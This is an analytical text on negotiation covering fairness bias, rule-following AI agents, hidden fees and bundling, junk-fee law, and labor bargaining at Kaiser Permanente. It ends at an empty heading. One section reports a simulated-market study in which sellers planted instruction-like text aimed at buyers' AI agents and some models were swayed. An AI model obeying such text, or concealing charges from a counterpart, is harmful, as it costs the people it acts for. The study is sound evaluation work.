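*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the most relevant evidence for the lease, a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. The researchers asked each side to name the districts it considered comparable to its own. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Some respondents may have named districts strategically, and something else could have caused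 both the different lists and the strikes. Still, the results are what one would expect if each side sincerely believed it had picked the right comparisons, as the landlord's agent and the tenant might when they choose comparable flats.

Past terms can bias people too. In a bargaining experiment, Gächter and Riedl found that a sense of entitlement affected opening offers, concessions, how long people bargained and whether they agreed. They call such an entitlement a "moral property right" that influences people whatever their legal rights are. A landlord whose last tenant paid $2,150 may see $2,025 as a loss even though it is better than the alternative.

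Warning people about the bias seems to do little. According to Babcock and Loewenstein, participants who read about it before negotiating disagreed as much as others and were no more likely to settle. Having participants list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating worked much better. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998), 4 percent of the pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the pairs who did not.

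This is an easy precaution for a representative to take. Before calling $2,100 fair, the landlord's agent can write down the best case for $1,950, including the neighbors' rents and the money the landlord would lose if the flat stood empty. This also helps the landlord, because an agent who knows what the tenant will say is less likely to hold out for a figure the tenant won't accept.

### Software that looks up the standard

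Software agents make some of this easier. A tenant's agent could collect hundreds of local rents in a few minutes and adjust them for size and condition. Letting agencies do this routinely, but most tenants wouldn't do it themselves. The landlord's agent would then gain little by mentioning only the recent lettings.

Agents could also choose the standard before they know what rent it produces. The two agents might agree to use the median rent for flats of this size within half a mile, let in the past six months, and only then look up the data. Like the participants who learned their roles late, neither could favor a formula for its result. But a letting agency already knows roughly which formulas produce high rents, and either agent could try several in private before proposing one. The safeguard works best if both sides commit to a formula early and take the data from a source that neither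 has already searched.

A wider search also helps only if the prices it finds are independent of the parties. Xie's paper cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalized prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19 percent over the best uniform price. They also estimated that these prices cut consumers' total surplus by 23 percent, although more than 60 percent of consumers paid less. If landlords' software sets each rent by what that tenant will probably pay, recent rents partly reflect how successfully landlords have used it to claim value.

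Automated fairness rules also create an obstacle of their own. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each follow a fixed rule about how much of the value the buyer should keep. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of the value as the seller's agent estimates it, so its price is (1 − η) times that estimate, m^S. The buyer's agent must secure a share σ of its own estimate, m^B. They trade only if

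(1 − η) m^S ≤ (1 − σ) m^B.

If both agents use the same share, the condition reduces to m^S ≤ m^B. They therefore reach no deal whenever the seller's agent thinks the item is worth more than the buyer's agent does, even though both follow the same rule.

The lease could fail in the same way. Suppose both sides tell their agents that a fair rent is 5 percent below the market. The landlord's agent estimates the market from recent lettings at $2,100 and asks for $1,995. The tenant's agent estimates it from the neighbors' rents at $1,950 and refuses to pay more than $1,852.50. Both agents follow their instructions exactly, and the two sides lose the $4,200 gain from a lease. To reach a deal, the landlord's agent would have to offer almost 12 percent below its own estimate. If the estimates were reversed, the landlord's agent would ask for $1,852.50 and the tenant's agent would accept at once,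 leaving the landlord a gain of only $530.

Proof that an agent obeyed its rule doesn't help, because the agents disagree about the value, not the rule. Xie therefore distinguishes evidence about what an agent has learned from evidence that it did what it promised. If the landlord's agent shows the tenant's agent its recent lettings, their estimates may move closer together, but the tenant may pay more. Proof that the landlord's agent kept to its rule could reassure a tenant who suspects overcharging. In one of Xie's numerical examples, such proof leads the buyer to relax a strict rule and the seller to choose a restrained one, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of providing the proof. Neither kind of evidence shows that 5 percent is the right discount. The paper is theoretical and has no experimental data, so it shows that matching rules can block a deal but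 not how often they will.

The failure also depends on the agents having no discretion, since neither principal in the model can override the rule once the agents have their estimates. Xie recommends a layered mandate with a firm budget limit, automatic acceptance when the agent is confident, requests for particular evidence when it isn't, and referral to the principal when more is at stake than would be lost by waiting. Under this mandate, the tenant's agent would treat $1,852.50 as a target, ask which flats the $1,995 was based on, and consult the tenant before rejecting a lease that would have left the tenant $1,960 a year better off.

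## Telling real joint gains from false ones

A lease that beats walking away can still contain terms the tenant would be better off without. Some look much like the upkeep and workshop trades, because the agent raises a new item, describes it as good for both sides and gets something in return. Such an added issue or bundle is a false joint gain if the counterpart, once they understood it, would judge that it left them worse off.

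### A service package on the lease

Suppose the agent and the tenant have settled on a rent of $2,000 with both trades, and the landlord then adds a service package of mailed air filters and an app for reporting faults. The package costs the landlord $60 a year and is worth $120 a year to the tenant. The landlord charges $600 a year for it, or $50 a month.

| Both trades included | Landlord | Tenant | Both together |
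|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of $2,000, no package | $2,300 | $1,900 | $4,200 |
| Rent of $2,000, package at $600 | $2,840 | $1,420 | $4,260 |
| Rent of $2,000, package at $90 | $2,330 | $1,930 | $4,260 |
| Rent of $2,040, no package | $2,780 | $1,420 | $4,200 |

The package adds $60 to the surplus, so it raises a joint-value score at either price. By Zhu and colleagues' efficiency measure, the lease scores 98.6 percent without the package and 100 percent with it at $600, even though the tenant loses $480.

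The service is a real gain, and any price between $60 and $120 would leave both sides better off. Every dollar above $120 is in effect extra rent. For the tenant, the lease with the $600 package is exactly as good as a lease at $2,040 without it.

A reviewer who wants a single number could multiply the two sides' gains instead of adding them, but the product can rise even when a package makes one side worse off. The product falls when one side's gain shrinks too far. Here the package lowers it from 4.37 million to 4.03 million, which counts against the package. But at a rent of $1,950, where the tenant starts out ahead, the same package raises the product from 4.25 million to 4.52 million, though it still costs the tenant $480. This happens because the product favors more equal deals, and an overpriced add-on can make a deal more equal.

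### How extra terms imitate a trade

An agent can invent an issue in order to concede it. Suppose a landlord's agent drafts a lease that bans bicycles in the hall, though the landlord doesn't mind them. The tenant objects, and the agent drops the ban in return for another $25 a month. This looks like logrolling, but the only difference from a lease that never mentioned bicycles is that the tenant pays the landlord $300 more a year. The trade would be real if bicycles scuffed the walls and cost the landlord $100 a year in paint, because the agent would then be giving something up.

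An agent can also add more terms than the tenant can evaluate. A lease might include twenty charges of $2 a month, each for something the tenant doesn't want. If checking and contesting a charge takes $30 worth of the tenant's time, none is worth contesting at $24 a year, but together they cost the tenant $480 a year. Long contracts can still serve both sides. For example, a clause about who clears a blocked drain may prevent an argument later.

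Bundling can hide what a tenant is paying for each item, as when one figure covers the flat, the filters and the app. It can also lower costs. A landlord with twenty flats might get broadband for $20 a month per flat, while a tenant buying it alone would pay $45. If the landlord charges $30, a tenant who wanted broadband saves $15 a month and the landlord makes $10. A tenant who never uses it loses $30 a month, so the same bundle can be a real gain for one tenant and a false one for another.

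Timing also matters. A tenant who buys a car in the fourth month may be glad to rent a parking space, and can turn it down without losing the flat. A compulsory charge that the tenant learns of late is different. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Invitation Homes, a large landlord, of leaving compulsory charges out of its advertised rents. The FTC said these charges could total $1,700 or more a year. According to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, applicants paid a $55 application fee and a $500 reservation fee before they learned of the other charges, and couldn't opt out of the services.

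Early fees make it easier to add charges later. A tenant who would lose a $500 reservation fee by withdrawing has reason to accept up to $500 more in charges than a tenant who paid no fee.

### Why competition may leave the charge hidden

Another landlord could expose the package by advertising flats with no service charge. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, asked why competitors often don't do this. If every customer were rational, hiding a price would fail. Customers would assume any hidden price was as high as it could be, so firms with moderate prices would publish theirs. The model therefore includes myopic customers, who choose a firm without thinking about add-ons.

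Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing. Competition forces Hilton's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80. A rival that charges $100, with free extras, could warn Hilton's guests about the extra charges. But a guest who heeds the warning can stay at Hilton and avoid the charges by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi. If she values that inconvenience at $10, her total at Hilton is $90, which is still less than the rival's $100, so she has no reason to switch. The warning therefore loses Hilton money without winning the rival any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

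In the general model, a share α of customers is myopic, p̄ is the most a firm can charge for the add-on, and e, which is less than p̄, is what it costs a customer to avoid it. Firms can keep the add-on price hidden in equilibrium when

α > e / p̄.

They then charge p̄ for the add-on. Under perfect competition, a main product that costs c to supply sells for c − αp̄. In the hotel example, the threshold is 10/20, or half the guests. If 60 percent of guests are myopic, the room sells for $88. Myopic guests pay $108 in total, while careful guests pay $88 and go to $10 worth of bother, for a total burden of $98. Myopic guests pay for the careful guests' discount, and the bother, which averages $4 a guest, benefits nobody. If only 40 percent were myopic, hotels could publish their prices, with the room at $90 and the extras at $10, and every guest would pay $100.

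The curse applies to add-ons that customers can avoid. When they can't avoid a charge, competing firms in the model still hide it but cut the main price by the same amount, so every customer pays the same total. Competition could undo the harm of the service package in a similar way. If it forced the landlord to give up the $540 profit on the package, the rent would fall by $45 a month, to $1,955. A tenant who bought the package would then be $60 better off than at $2,000 without it, and one who declined it would be $540 better off. But in the negotiated lease, the parties settled the rent before the package came up, so the tenant gets nothing back.

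Customers do learn, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, and firms invent new fees. In a survey for the British Treasury, half the respondents said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. Tenants, who may sign a lease only every few years, probably learn more slowly.

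### What sellers gain by hiding a price

In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan tested how the presentation of a price affects real buyers. They ran 80 auctions, half for music CDs and half for Xbox games, and fixed the lowest total a buyer could pay while varying how much of it was the opening bid and how much was shipping. In theory the split shouldn't matter, but when the lowest total was under 30 percent of the retail price, a low opening bid with a high shipping charge brought in more money.

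Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, used field and natural experiments in online auctions to vary the size of the shipping charge and whether sellers disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue. When the charge was low, sellers did better by disclosing it, so a buyer has some reason to suspect a seller who doesn't mention the fee. Changes in the number of bidders didn't explain either result. An earlier working paper by Hossain and Morgan, with the same title, found that the advantage of shifting the price into shipping vanished when buyers could see each part of the price. The advantage also disappeared when eBay began displaying shipping fees prominently, yet sellers' average revenue seems to have gone up.

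Showing buyers the full price can also reduce a seller's revenue. *Price Salience and Product Choice* reports a large field experiment on the ticket resale site StubHub, which showed compulsory fees to some buyers from the start and to others only late in the purchase. Buyers who saw the fees early bought fewer tickets and cheaper seats, and the move to lower-quality seats accounted for at least 28 percent of the fall in revenue. Buyers who saw the fees late found it hard to compare prices and spent more than they otherwise would have. Some of the sales with late fees would therefore have failed the test of whether the buyer would still agree with the full price in view.

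These buyers were spending small or moderate sums on standard goods. A tenant has more reason to read a year's lease, but less chance to compare its terms with others, because charges differ from flat to flat.

### What the law requires sellers to show

The main American rule on deceptive fees covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including offers on third-party platforms, and took effect on May 12, 2025, according to the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*. The FTC had first proposed a rule for many more industries. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) forbids sellers from leaving mandatory charges out of advertised prices or misrepresenting a fee's purpose, amount or refundability. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging* explains that the rule protects business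 customers as well as consumers.

The FTC's all-in pricing rule governs how sellers present a price but doesn't limit the price. TicketNews' *FTC Clarifies Impending “All-In” Pricing Rules With FAQ* (2025) quotes FTC guidance describing the rule as "not prohibiting any type or amount of fee". A hotel could charge $600 for air filters if it included the charge in the advertised total.

*FTC Launches Anticipated Rulemaking on Rental Housing Fee Practices* (Harris, 2026) reports that the FTC left ordinary leases out of the rule in December 2024, then published a notice with 74 questions about rental fees in March 2026. The notice is an early step toward a rule and doesn't bind landlords. Infobae's *Inquilinos en Estados Unidos dicen basta al aumento de tarifas ocultas* (2026) reports that almost 400 of the 471 public comments backed regulation or described problems with fees. More than 60 opposed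 regulation, mostly from property industry groups, who argued that limits on reasonable fees would raise basic rents and that renting is too complicated for a single price.

The FTC brings cases against individual landlords under its general power to stop deceptive practices. Invitation Homes settled for $48 million. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, settled for $24 million in December 2025, and a week later the FTC sent warning letters to 13 providers of property management software, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

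In November 2026, Progress Residential and its owner agreed to pay $49.75 million to settle an FTC lawsuit over alleged deceptive pricing. The proposed settlement requires them to advertise the true monthly total, including compulsory recurring fees (El Cronista, *Families score a victory against a major rental company*, 2026). The company said that the deal contains no admission of wrongdoing and that its practices were transparent and fair (Athrappully, *Largest US Single-Family Landlord Settles FTC Lawsuit Over Alleged Deceptive Pricing*, 2026). Some states have broader laws. California's ban on hidden fees, in force since July 2024, applies to businesses that sell or lease goods and services for personal use (Fenwick, *The FTC Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees FAQs and Guidance*).

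The United Kingdom has a broader rule. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required traders in any sector to include compulsory charges in the price when they invite consumers to buy. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. The rule doesn't cover sales between businesses. In England, the Tenant Fees Act 2019 also bars landlords from requiring payments outside a permitted list, which includes rent, capped deposits and some household bills. An English landlord could raise the rent to cover the service package but generally couldn't make the tenant pay a separate fee for it.

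If the landlord in the example had to follow the Progress terms and made the package compulsory, the landlord would have to advertise the rent as $2,050, and the tenant could then compare the flat with others. Neither country's disclosure rules would help a tenant who agreed to an optional $600 package that the landlord had described accurately, or who paid $25 a month to keep a bicycle in the hall.

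### Whether buying agents see through the presentation

A software agent doesn't get bored reading a long lease, so we might expect it to catch what tired people miss. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Some agents shopped for customers who wanted particular dishes or building work, and others sold for restaurants and contractors. A customer's score was the value of a complete order minus its price, and an order that lacked a required item or amenity was worth nothing.

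Given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers. But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, that total fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

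The agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. An agent that accepts the first acceptable proposal can't notice that a later one leaves out a $600 package.

The models varied more in their resistance to false claims. Some sellers advertised fake awards, invented reviews, or planted text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent much more of their customers' money to the dishonest sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the sales talk but was swayed by the stronger planted instructions in the restaurant market.

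Bansal and colleagues didn't test hidden fees or bundles, and newer models may compare offers more patiently. Their results suggest that resisting boasts and comparing offers are separate skills, and a buyer of an agent should check both. Using even a good agent creates a new way to hide information from the shopper. In the opinion article *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, Manchon and two co-authors (2026) point out that a shopper who sends an agent gets back a short list and can't see which products the agent dropped or whether a seller paid for a place on it.

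### Checking a deal term by term

A reviewer can start by checking the price of each item separately. If a comparable package sells elsewhere for $100, the landlord has to justify the other $500 of the $600 charge. But judging each item only by one side's gain can wrongly reject real logrolling, which consists of concessions that look bad in isolation, as the upkeep does for the tenant. For each term, the reviewer should compare its value to the side that gets it with its cost to the side that gives it, and list payments separately. Both lease trades then pass easily. The package also passes, since it is worth $60 more to the tenant than it costs the landlord, but the $600 charge is five times what the service is worth to the tenant.

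Comparing the deal with the same deal minus the item catches more false gains, provided the reviewer picks the right baseline. The tenant's $1,420 is more than the $0 from walking away or the $600 from the plain lease, but less than the $1,900 the tenant would get from the same lease without the package. For the bicycle rule, the right baseline is a lease that never mentions bicycles, because an agent can make any concession look generous by starting from a restriction nobody wanted.

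It also helps to ask whether the tenant would still agree after learning both sides' values. The reviewer has to ask this about the package, not the lease as a whole. If the landlord refused to let the flat without the package, a fully informed tenant would still sign, because $1,420 is better than nothing. But the tenant would turn down the package if the same lease were available without it.

This last test can be too strict if the reviewer applies it to every term. A tenant who learned that the upkeep saves the landlord $1,500 might hold out for a lower rent but would still want the trade. The tenant and landlord would disagree only over how to divide a real gain.

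Each check needs an estimate of what the tenant values, and the landlord's agent may guess wrong. An agent who sincerely but wrongly believes that the package is worth $700 to the tenant will see a joint gain at $600. Making the package optional and pricing it separately avoids the guess, because tenants who want it will take it. This works less well for something like the broadband contract if the low price depends on every flat joining. In that case, the landlord can show tenants that they would pay $45 on their own.

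The landlord can give up the false gain without losing anything that an open negotiation would have produced. The agent could sell the package for $90 and ask for a rent of $2,042.50, leaving the landlord with the same $2,840 and the tenant with the same $1,420. The tenant might refuse that rent or point to the neighbors' $1,950. An agent who prefers the $600 package for that reason is counting on the tenant not to notice the increase.

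## Interest-based bargaining in labor relations and its record

A principal can misjudge a deal as easily as a counterpart can. A landlord who hoped for $2,150 and gets a lease at $2,000 with a workshop clause may think the agent gave in, even though both trades together make the lease worth $1,100 a year more to the landlord than a plain lease at that rent. Union negotiators face this problem with almost every contract, because members usually vote on it. Many unions and employers have still tried integrative bargaining, which they call interest-based or mutual-gains bargaining.

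### How unions and employers do it

Negotiators from both sides start by training together, often with outside facilitators. They then collect information jointly, such as absence records or the employer's accounts, so they spend less time disputing each other's figures. Next they restate their demands as interests. For example, a hospital that demands fewer sick days may need enough nurses on every shift, and a union that refuses may want nurses to be able to stay home with a sick child. Joint groups list possible arrangements without committing to any, compare them by standards both sides accept, such as cost, and draft recommendations for the chief negotiators to turn into a contract. The union's members then vote on whether to ratify it, and senior managers approve it for the employer.

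The ratification vote makes the negotiators' job harder. According to *In Whose Interest?* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Kochan and Wells, 2001), the people whom negotiators represent tend to raise issues as demands and often look for tangible results when they vote. Better trust between the two bargaining teams is a real gain, but it is hard to show to members.

Walton and McKersie distinguished integrative from distributive bargaining in their 1965 book. They also described intraorganizational bargaining, in which negotiators have to get the people on their own side to agree among themselves and to expect something the other side might accept.

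Suppose two sisters own the flat in the lease example and share the rent equally. One handles repairs, so the upkeep trade saves her $1,500 a year. The other lives downstairs and would bear the $400 cost of the workshop. With the rent unchanged, the sisters together gain $1,100 from the two trades, but the one downstairs loses $400. She has good reason to vote against the lease unless her sister pays her at least that much. An agent who has found the trades with the tenant therefore also has to work out a deal between the sisters.

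### Kaiser Permanente in 2005

The best-documented case is Kaiser Permanente, a not-for-profit American health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics. After a period of strikes, Kaiser and a coalition of its unions formed a partnership in 1997, and in 2000 they used interest-based bargaining to reach their first national contract. For the next one, in 2005, they let researchers observe the talks, including each side's private meetings. *Negotiating in Partnership* (McKersie, Kochan and colleagues, 2006) describes those talks in unusual detail, but it is not entirely detached, because a Kaiser partnership trust paid for the study and the researchers sometimes advised the negotiators.

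Eight joint groups, each with its own subject, met for 15 days between March and June and produced more than 250 pages of recommendations. In the researchers' survey of participants, 85 percent of respondents were satisfied that their group's recommendations met the unions' key interests, and 77 percent were satisfied that they met management's.

Sick leave was the hardest subject apart from pay. Marty Gilbert, a pediatrician on the management side, arrived with orders to reform a policy that his medical director blamed for excessive absence. In the group, managers came to see that their own habit of refusing time off was part of the problem, and Gilbert came to champion the joint plan. Most people outside the group, in both management and the unions, disliked the plan at first, partly because it was hard to understand. They usually supported it once someone had patiently explained it, and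 many then explained it to others. The final contract largely followed the plan.

The cooperative mood ended when the talks turned to pay. The unions wanted a share of Kaiser's recent profits, while management had forecasts of harder years. The unions' opening package included raises of 6 percent a year, and managers calculated that the package would add 23 percent to costs in the first year. Leslie Margolin, management's chief negotiator, told the unions that the two sides seemed to be living in separate universes, and her team left without making an offer. A member of her team later said that management's first offer was as ridiculously low as the unions' was high. The two sides settled at 3:30 one morning, hours before union delegates were due to arrive, on first-year raises of 5 percent in four regions and 4 percent in the others.

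Much of the difficulty in that last week came from within each side. Margolin had to report by phone to regional and medical leaders who wanted a cheaper deal than she thought the unions would sign. The chief executive finally asked her what she needed, then polled the leaders one by one until they agreed. On the union side, the largest union had about 60 percent of the coalition's members. When its leader returned from a private conversation with Margolin and another manager, the other unions' leaders were furious because they thought the terms served only the largest union. That union agreed to reallocate some of the money.

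More than 90 percent of the union members who voted ratified the Kaiser contract. In a survey afterward, 65 percent of union respondents but only 42 percent of managers were satisfied that the national talks had addressed their key interests. Fewer than half of the people surveyed replied, and only about 50 respondents were managers. Still, the managers' complaints were specific. One said that pay in Southern California was already 16 percent above the market, and that the company had settled without the firm performance requirements it had called its top priority. Another executive thought the contract would help Kaiser carry out its wider strategy, including better customer service.

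### What negotiators across the country reported

Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues conducted a national telephone survey for the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the US agency that mediates labor disputes. They took a random sample of contracts from the mid-1990s and compared the 586 for which the chief negotiators on both sides answered. About 49 percent of the union negotiators and 35 percent of the managers had used interest-based bargaining at some point. Among those who had, 80 percent of managers preferred it to traditional bargaining, but only 60 percent of union negotiators did.

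Union negotiators who had used interest-based bargaining were no more likely than others to report a wage increase in their latest contract (96 percent in both groups) or higher benefits (about 70 percent). They were more likely to report new or restructured joint committees (29 percent versus 18 percent). This fits the 2005 talks at Kaiser, where the method worked better on the organization of work than on pay. But these negotiators could have used the method at any point in their careers, so many of their latest contracts may have come from ordinary bargaining.

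The contracts also differed between users who preferred the method and users who didn't.

| New terms in the latest contract | Union negotiators who prefer the method | Union negotiators who don't | Managers who prefer the method | Managers who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benefits | 51% | 86% | 51% | 76% |
| Lower benefits | 19% | 13% | 21% | 46% |
| More flexible work rules | 29% | 21% | 40% | 51% |
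| Better job security | 26% | 41% | 8% | 12% |
| More worker input into decisions | 26% | 11% | 21% | 13% |

Union negotiators who liked the method had won higher benefits and better job security much less often than those who disliked it. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues thought that this pattern, if it persisted, would reinforce a common fear among union negotiators that problem solving leaves them open to management's power. But managers who liked the method had also obtained benefit cuts and flexible work rules less often than managers who disliked it, so the results don't seem to simply favor employers. Negotiators may like problem solving more when they disagree less over benefits.

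The answers are also unreliable. Asked about the same set of contracts, union negotiators reported better job security more than twice as often as managers did. The survey recorded only whether a contract had new language on a subject, not what the language was. It gives unions good reason to check who gained from a cooperative contract, but it doesn't show who did.

*Taking Stock* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Kochan, 2004), which drew on two national surveys, found that nearly half of the parties had some experience with interest-based bargaining but that relatively few thought their relationships were improving.

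One reason interest-based bargaining spreads but doesn't last is that the people who know it keep leaving. Cutcher-Gershenfeld noted in an article on training that unions elect, and employers select, thousands of new bargaining teams every year. In the national survey, about a third of the negotiators had more than 20 years' experience, so many would soon retire. New teams may not want to take the time to train, and even at Kaiser some participants thought there was too much training. Both chief negotiators disagreed because, in their experience, problem solving tends to break down without it. After Kaiser's national settlement, more than 1,000 people negotiated local terms at 44 tables. Most hadn't taken part in the national talks, and they generally bargained in the traditional way.

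### Strikes at Kaiser

By 2015, Kaiser and its unions had reached four national agreements amid "relative labor peace", according to *What's the Deal With Bargaining?* (2015), an article in the partnership's own magazine. But in October 2023, 75,000 Kaiser workers went on strike for three days over wages and staffing (Fortune, 2023).

The next big dispute involved the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a separate group that represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees. Its 2025 talks included both methods. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes a joint subgroup that spent more than 150 hours on how Kaiser should introduce artificial intelligence. The unions wanted a say from the moment Kaiser identified a problem that software might solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and about how many parts of the organization make such decisions. The two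 sides agreed on a national task force with five members from each side, and on training Kaiser's 3,500 existing workplace teams to propose their own uses for AI. The task force will review plans, hear concerns and make recommendations, and its members are to include executives who make the investment decisions.

The talks on pay led to two strikes. In early October 2025, Kaiser offered raises totaling 21.5 percent over the contract, and the Alliance's unions struck for five days that month. In December, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Massive Kaiser Permanente strike ends, though contracts are still being finalized*, Kaiser accused a union negotiator of using evidence of misconduct as a bargaining chip. The union, UNAC/UHCP, denied it and filed a charge accusing Kaiser of avoiding negotiations. Kaiser then moved the unresolved issues to local tables, and on January 26, 2026, about 31,000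 nurses and other staff walked out for four weeks.

The union accepted the 21.5 percent Kaiser had offered in October, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Thousands of Kaiser Permanente nurses return to work after historic monthlong strike* (2026) reported. Four weeks without wages is about 8 percent of a year's pay. The union said it had also won real protections on staffing, but neither side had published the details when the strike ended, so it is hard to judge whether the strike was worth it to members. By April, the Alliance's members had ratified 52 local agreements.

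The strikes are weak evidence against interest-based bargaining, because the parties used it to bargain over AI and apparently not over pay. Inflation also made a pay dispute likely. In *Alliance union agreements ratified*, two Kaiser executives, Holmes and Peasnall (2026), acknowledged that it had put employees under significant economic pressure during the previous contract. But some people also claim that working together on shared problems builds enough trust to carry the parties through a fight over money, and the strikes do count against that claim, because Kaiser and its unions had 28 years of practice.

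The agreement on AI survived the strikes. Kochan and colleagues credit interest-based bargaining for it and think traditional bargaining wouldn't have produced the same result. They may be right, but there was no comparison group, and one of them had earlier presented both sides with a framework for involving workers. Hollywood's writers and actors won contract terms on AI by striking in 2023, though those terms covered different concerns.

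### The union critique and the defense

Some unionists object to interest-based bargaining itself. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2001) argued in presentation notes that workers won shorter hours and better pensions by mobilizing over employers' objections, and that agreed objective criteria had very little to do with it. In its view, workers and employers have some important common interests but profoundly different ones overall, and their bargaining should reflect that.

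A union official who bargains cooperatively can also be accused of selling out, much like the cooperative lawyer who protects a reputation at a client's expense. At Kaiser, one union representative said that stewards were torn between being good partners and being strong representatives. The California Nurses Association stayed outside the partnership, criticized the unions in it, and competed with one of them for members, so a union leader who made a reasonable concession on sick leave could expect a rival to call it a betrayal.

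Defenders can point to the results on issues other than pay. In *The Case for Partnership*, an account of Kaiser's 2015 contract, Kaiser executive Dabney (2015) recommends the interest-based approach to other organizations, for the workplace as well as the bargaining table. Managers have an interest in recommending it, but they were the less satisfied side in 2005, which suggests that employers don't always come out ahead.

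The critics and the more careful defenders agree that cooperation doesn't replace power. Kochan and colleagues say that workers need both formal ways to be heard and enough leverage to make an employer open to compromise. In 2005, Margolin told Southern California's leaders that if they left the national talks, the unions "would strike you in a blink". She was using the unions' power to persuade her own side to cooperate with the unions. Meanwhile, some union negotiators realized that they hadn't prepared their members for a strike if the talks failed. A union in that position has a worse alternative to a deal, so it will probably get less from the talks, however cooperative they are.

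### Showing the principal why a deal is good

The sick-leave plan at Kaiser suggests that any representative can ease the suspicion of selling out by explaining the reasoning behind a deal. People who saw only the terms disliked them, but those who heard the reasoning usually changed their minds. Similarly, if a landlord has put a value on each term before the talks, the agent can use those values to explain the result. A landlord who hasn't thought about what repairs cost may judge the agent by the rent alone. An agent who expects this has a reason to negotiate a plain lease at a higher rent, even if it is worth less to the landlord.

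Consulting the principal during the talks is better than explaining everything at the end. Kaiser's regional leaders followed the last week by phone and kept asking for terms that the negotiators in the room knew they could not get. McKersie and colleagues recommended bringing the key managers together in person for the final decisions. The landlord's agent could also raise the workshop with the landlord as soon as the tenant mentions it, while the landlord can still object.

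An explanation can also mislead if it only compares a plain lease with one that includes both trades at $2,000. That comparison shows that the trades were worth making, but not that the agent got the landlord a good share of the gain. With the same trades at $2,100, the landlord would gain $3,500. An agent who stopped at $2,000 to be fair to the tenant should therefore tell the landlord that a higher rent might have been possible and explain why they didn't press for it. The landlord can then approve that choice or tell the agent to ask for more before anyone signs.

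## Improving a signed deal and computing better ones

Negotiators normally stop talking after the landlord approves a lease and both sides sign it. Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, suggested that the parties keep the signed deal and look for a second one, which replaces the first only if both sides prefer it. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes this as a pause before the parties carry out the agreement, in which they ask each other whether they can improve it.

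### What the first signature protects

Suppose the agent and the tenant never discussed repairs or workshops and signed the plain lease at $2,000, which gives the landlord a gain of $1,200 and the tenant $600. A week later the agent asks whether anything in the lease could work better for both sides. The tenant mentions wanting a workshop, the agent mentions the cost of repairs, and they find the two trades, which add $2,400 to the surplus. With the rent unchanged, the trades would give the landlord another $1,100 and the tenant another $1,300. If they split the new gain equally, the tenant pays another $100 a year, which raises the rent to about $2,008 a month and leaves each side $1,200 better off than under the signed lease.

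| | Monthly rent | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed lease, no trades | $2,000 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Both trades, new gain split equally | about $2,008 | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| Both trades, landlord takes all the new gain | about $2,108 | $3,600 | $600 |
| Both trades, nothing signed, landlord takes everything | about $2,158 | $4,200 | $0 |

Disclosure is safer after signing because either side can refuse the second deal and keep the first. If the tenant had revealed both values with nothing signed, an agent who exploited them could have raised the rent to almost $2,158. Once the lease is signed, the tenant can turn down any rent above about $2,108. The landlord can't end up with less than $1,200 either, so a loyal agent can safely be more open.

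However, the signed lease doesn't protect the tenant's share of the new gain. An agent who lies about the landlord's values can still take all $2,400 by asking for $2,108. The protection the lease does give ends after 12 months. At renewal, the agent will know what the workshop is worth to the tenant, and the tenant will have no signed deal to fall back on.

The parties can reduce the first risk by agreeing to split any gains equally before either says anything about the terms. This also gives a weak tenant a reason to join the search, because the tenant can expect half of any gains they find.

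Splitting the new gain equally preserves any inequality in the first deal. The landlord was $600 ahead of the tenant under the plain lease and is still $600 ahead at $2,008. If the agent had negotiated a first rent of $2,049, the signed lease would have gained the landlord $1,788 and the tenant $12, and an equal split of the new gain would raise those totals to $2,988 and $1,212. An agent who wants as much as possible for the landlord therefore has good reason to propose a second round, but no reason to be more generous to the tenant in the first.

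Agents may have their own reasons for not proposing a post-settlement settlement. An agent who brings the landlord a better lease a week later may be asked why they missed it the first time. A union negotiator whose members have just ratified a contract would have to ask them to vote again. In *Postsettlement settlements*, a chapter for business readers, an admirer of the idea reports never having met a business person who knew about it.

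### Software that searches for better deals

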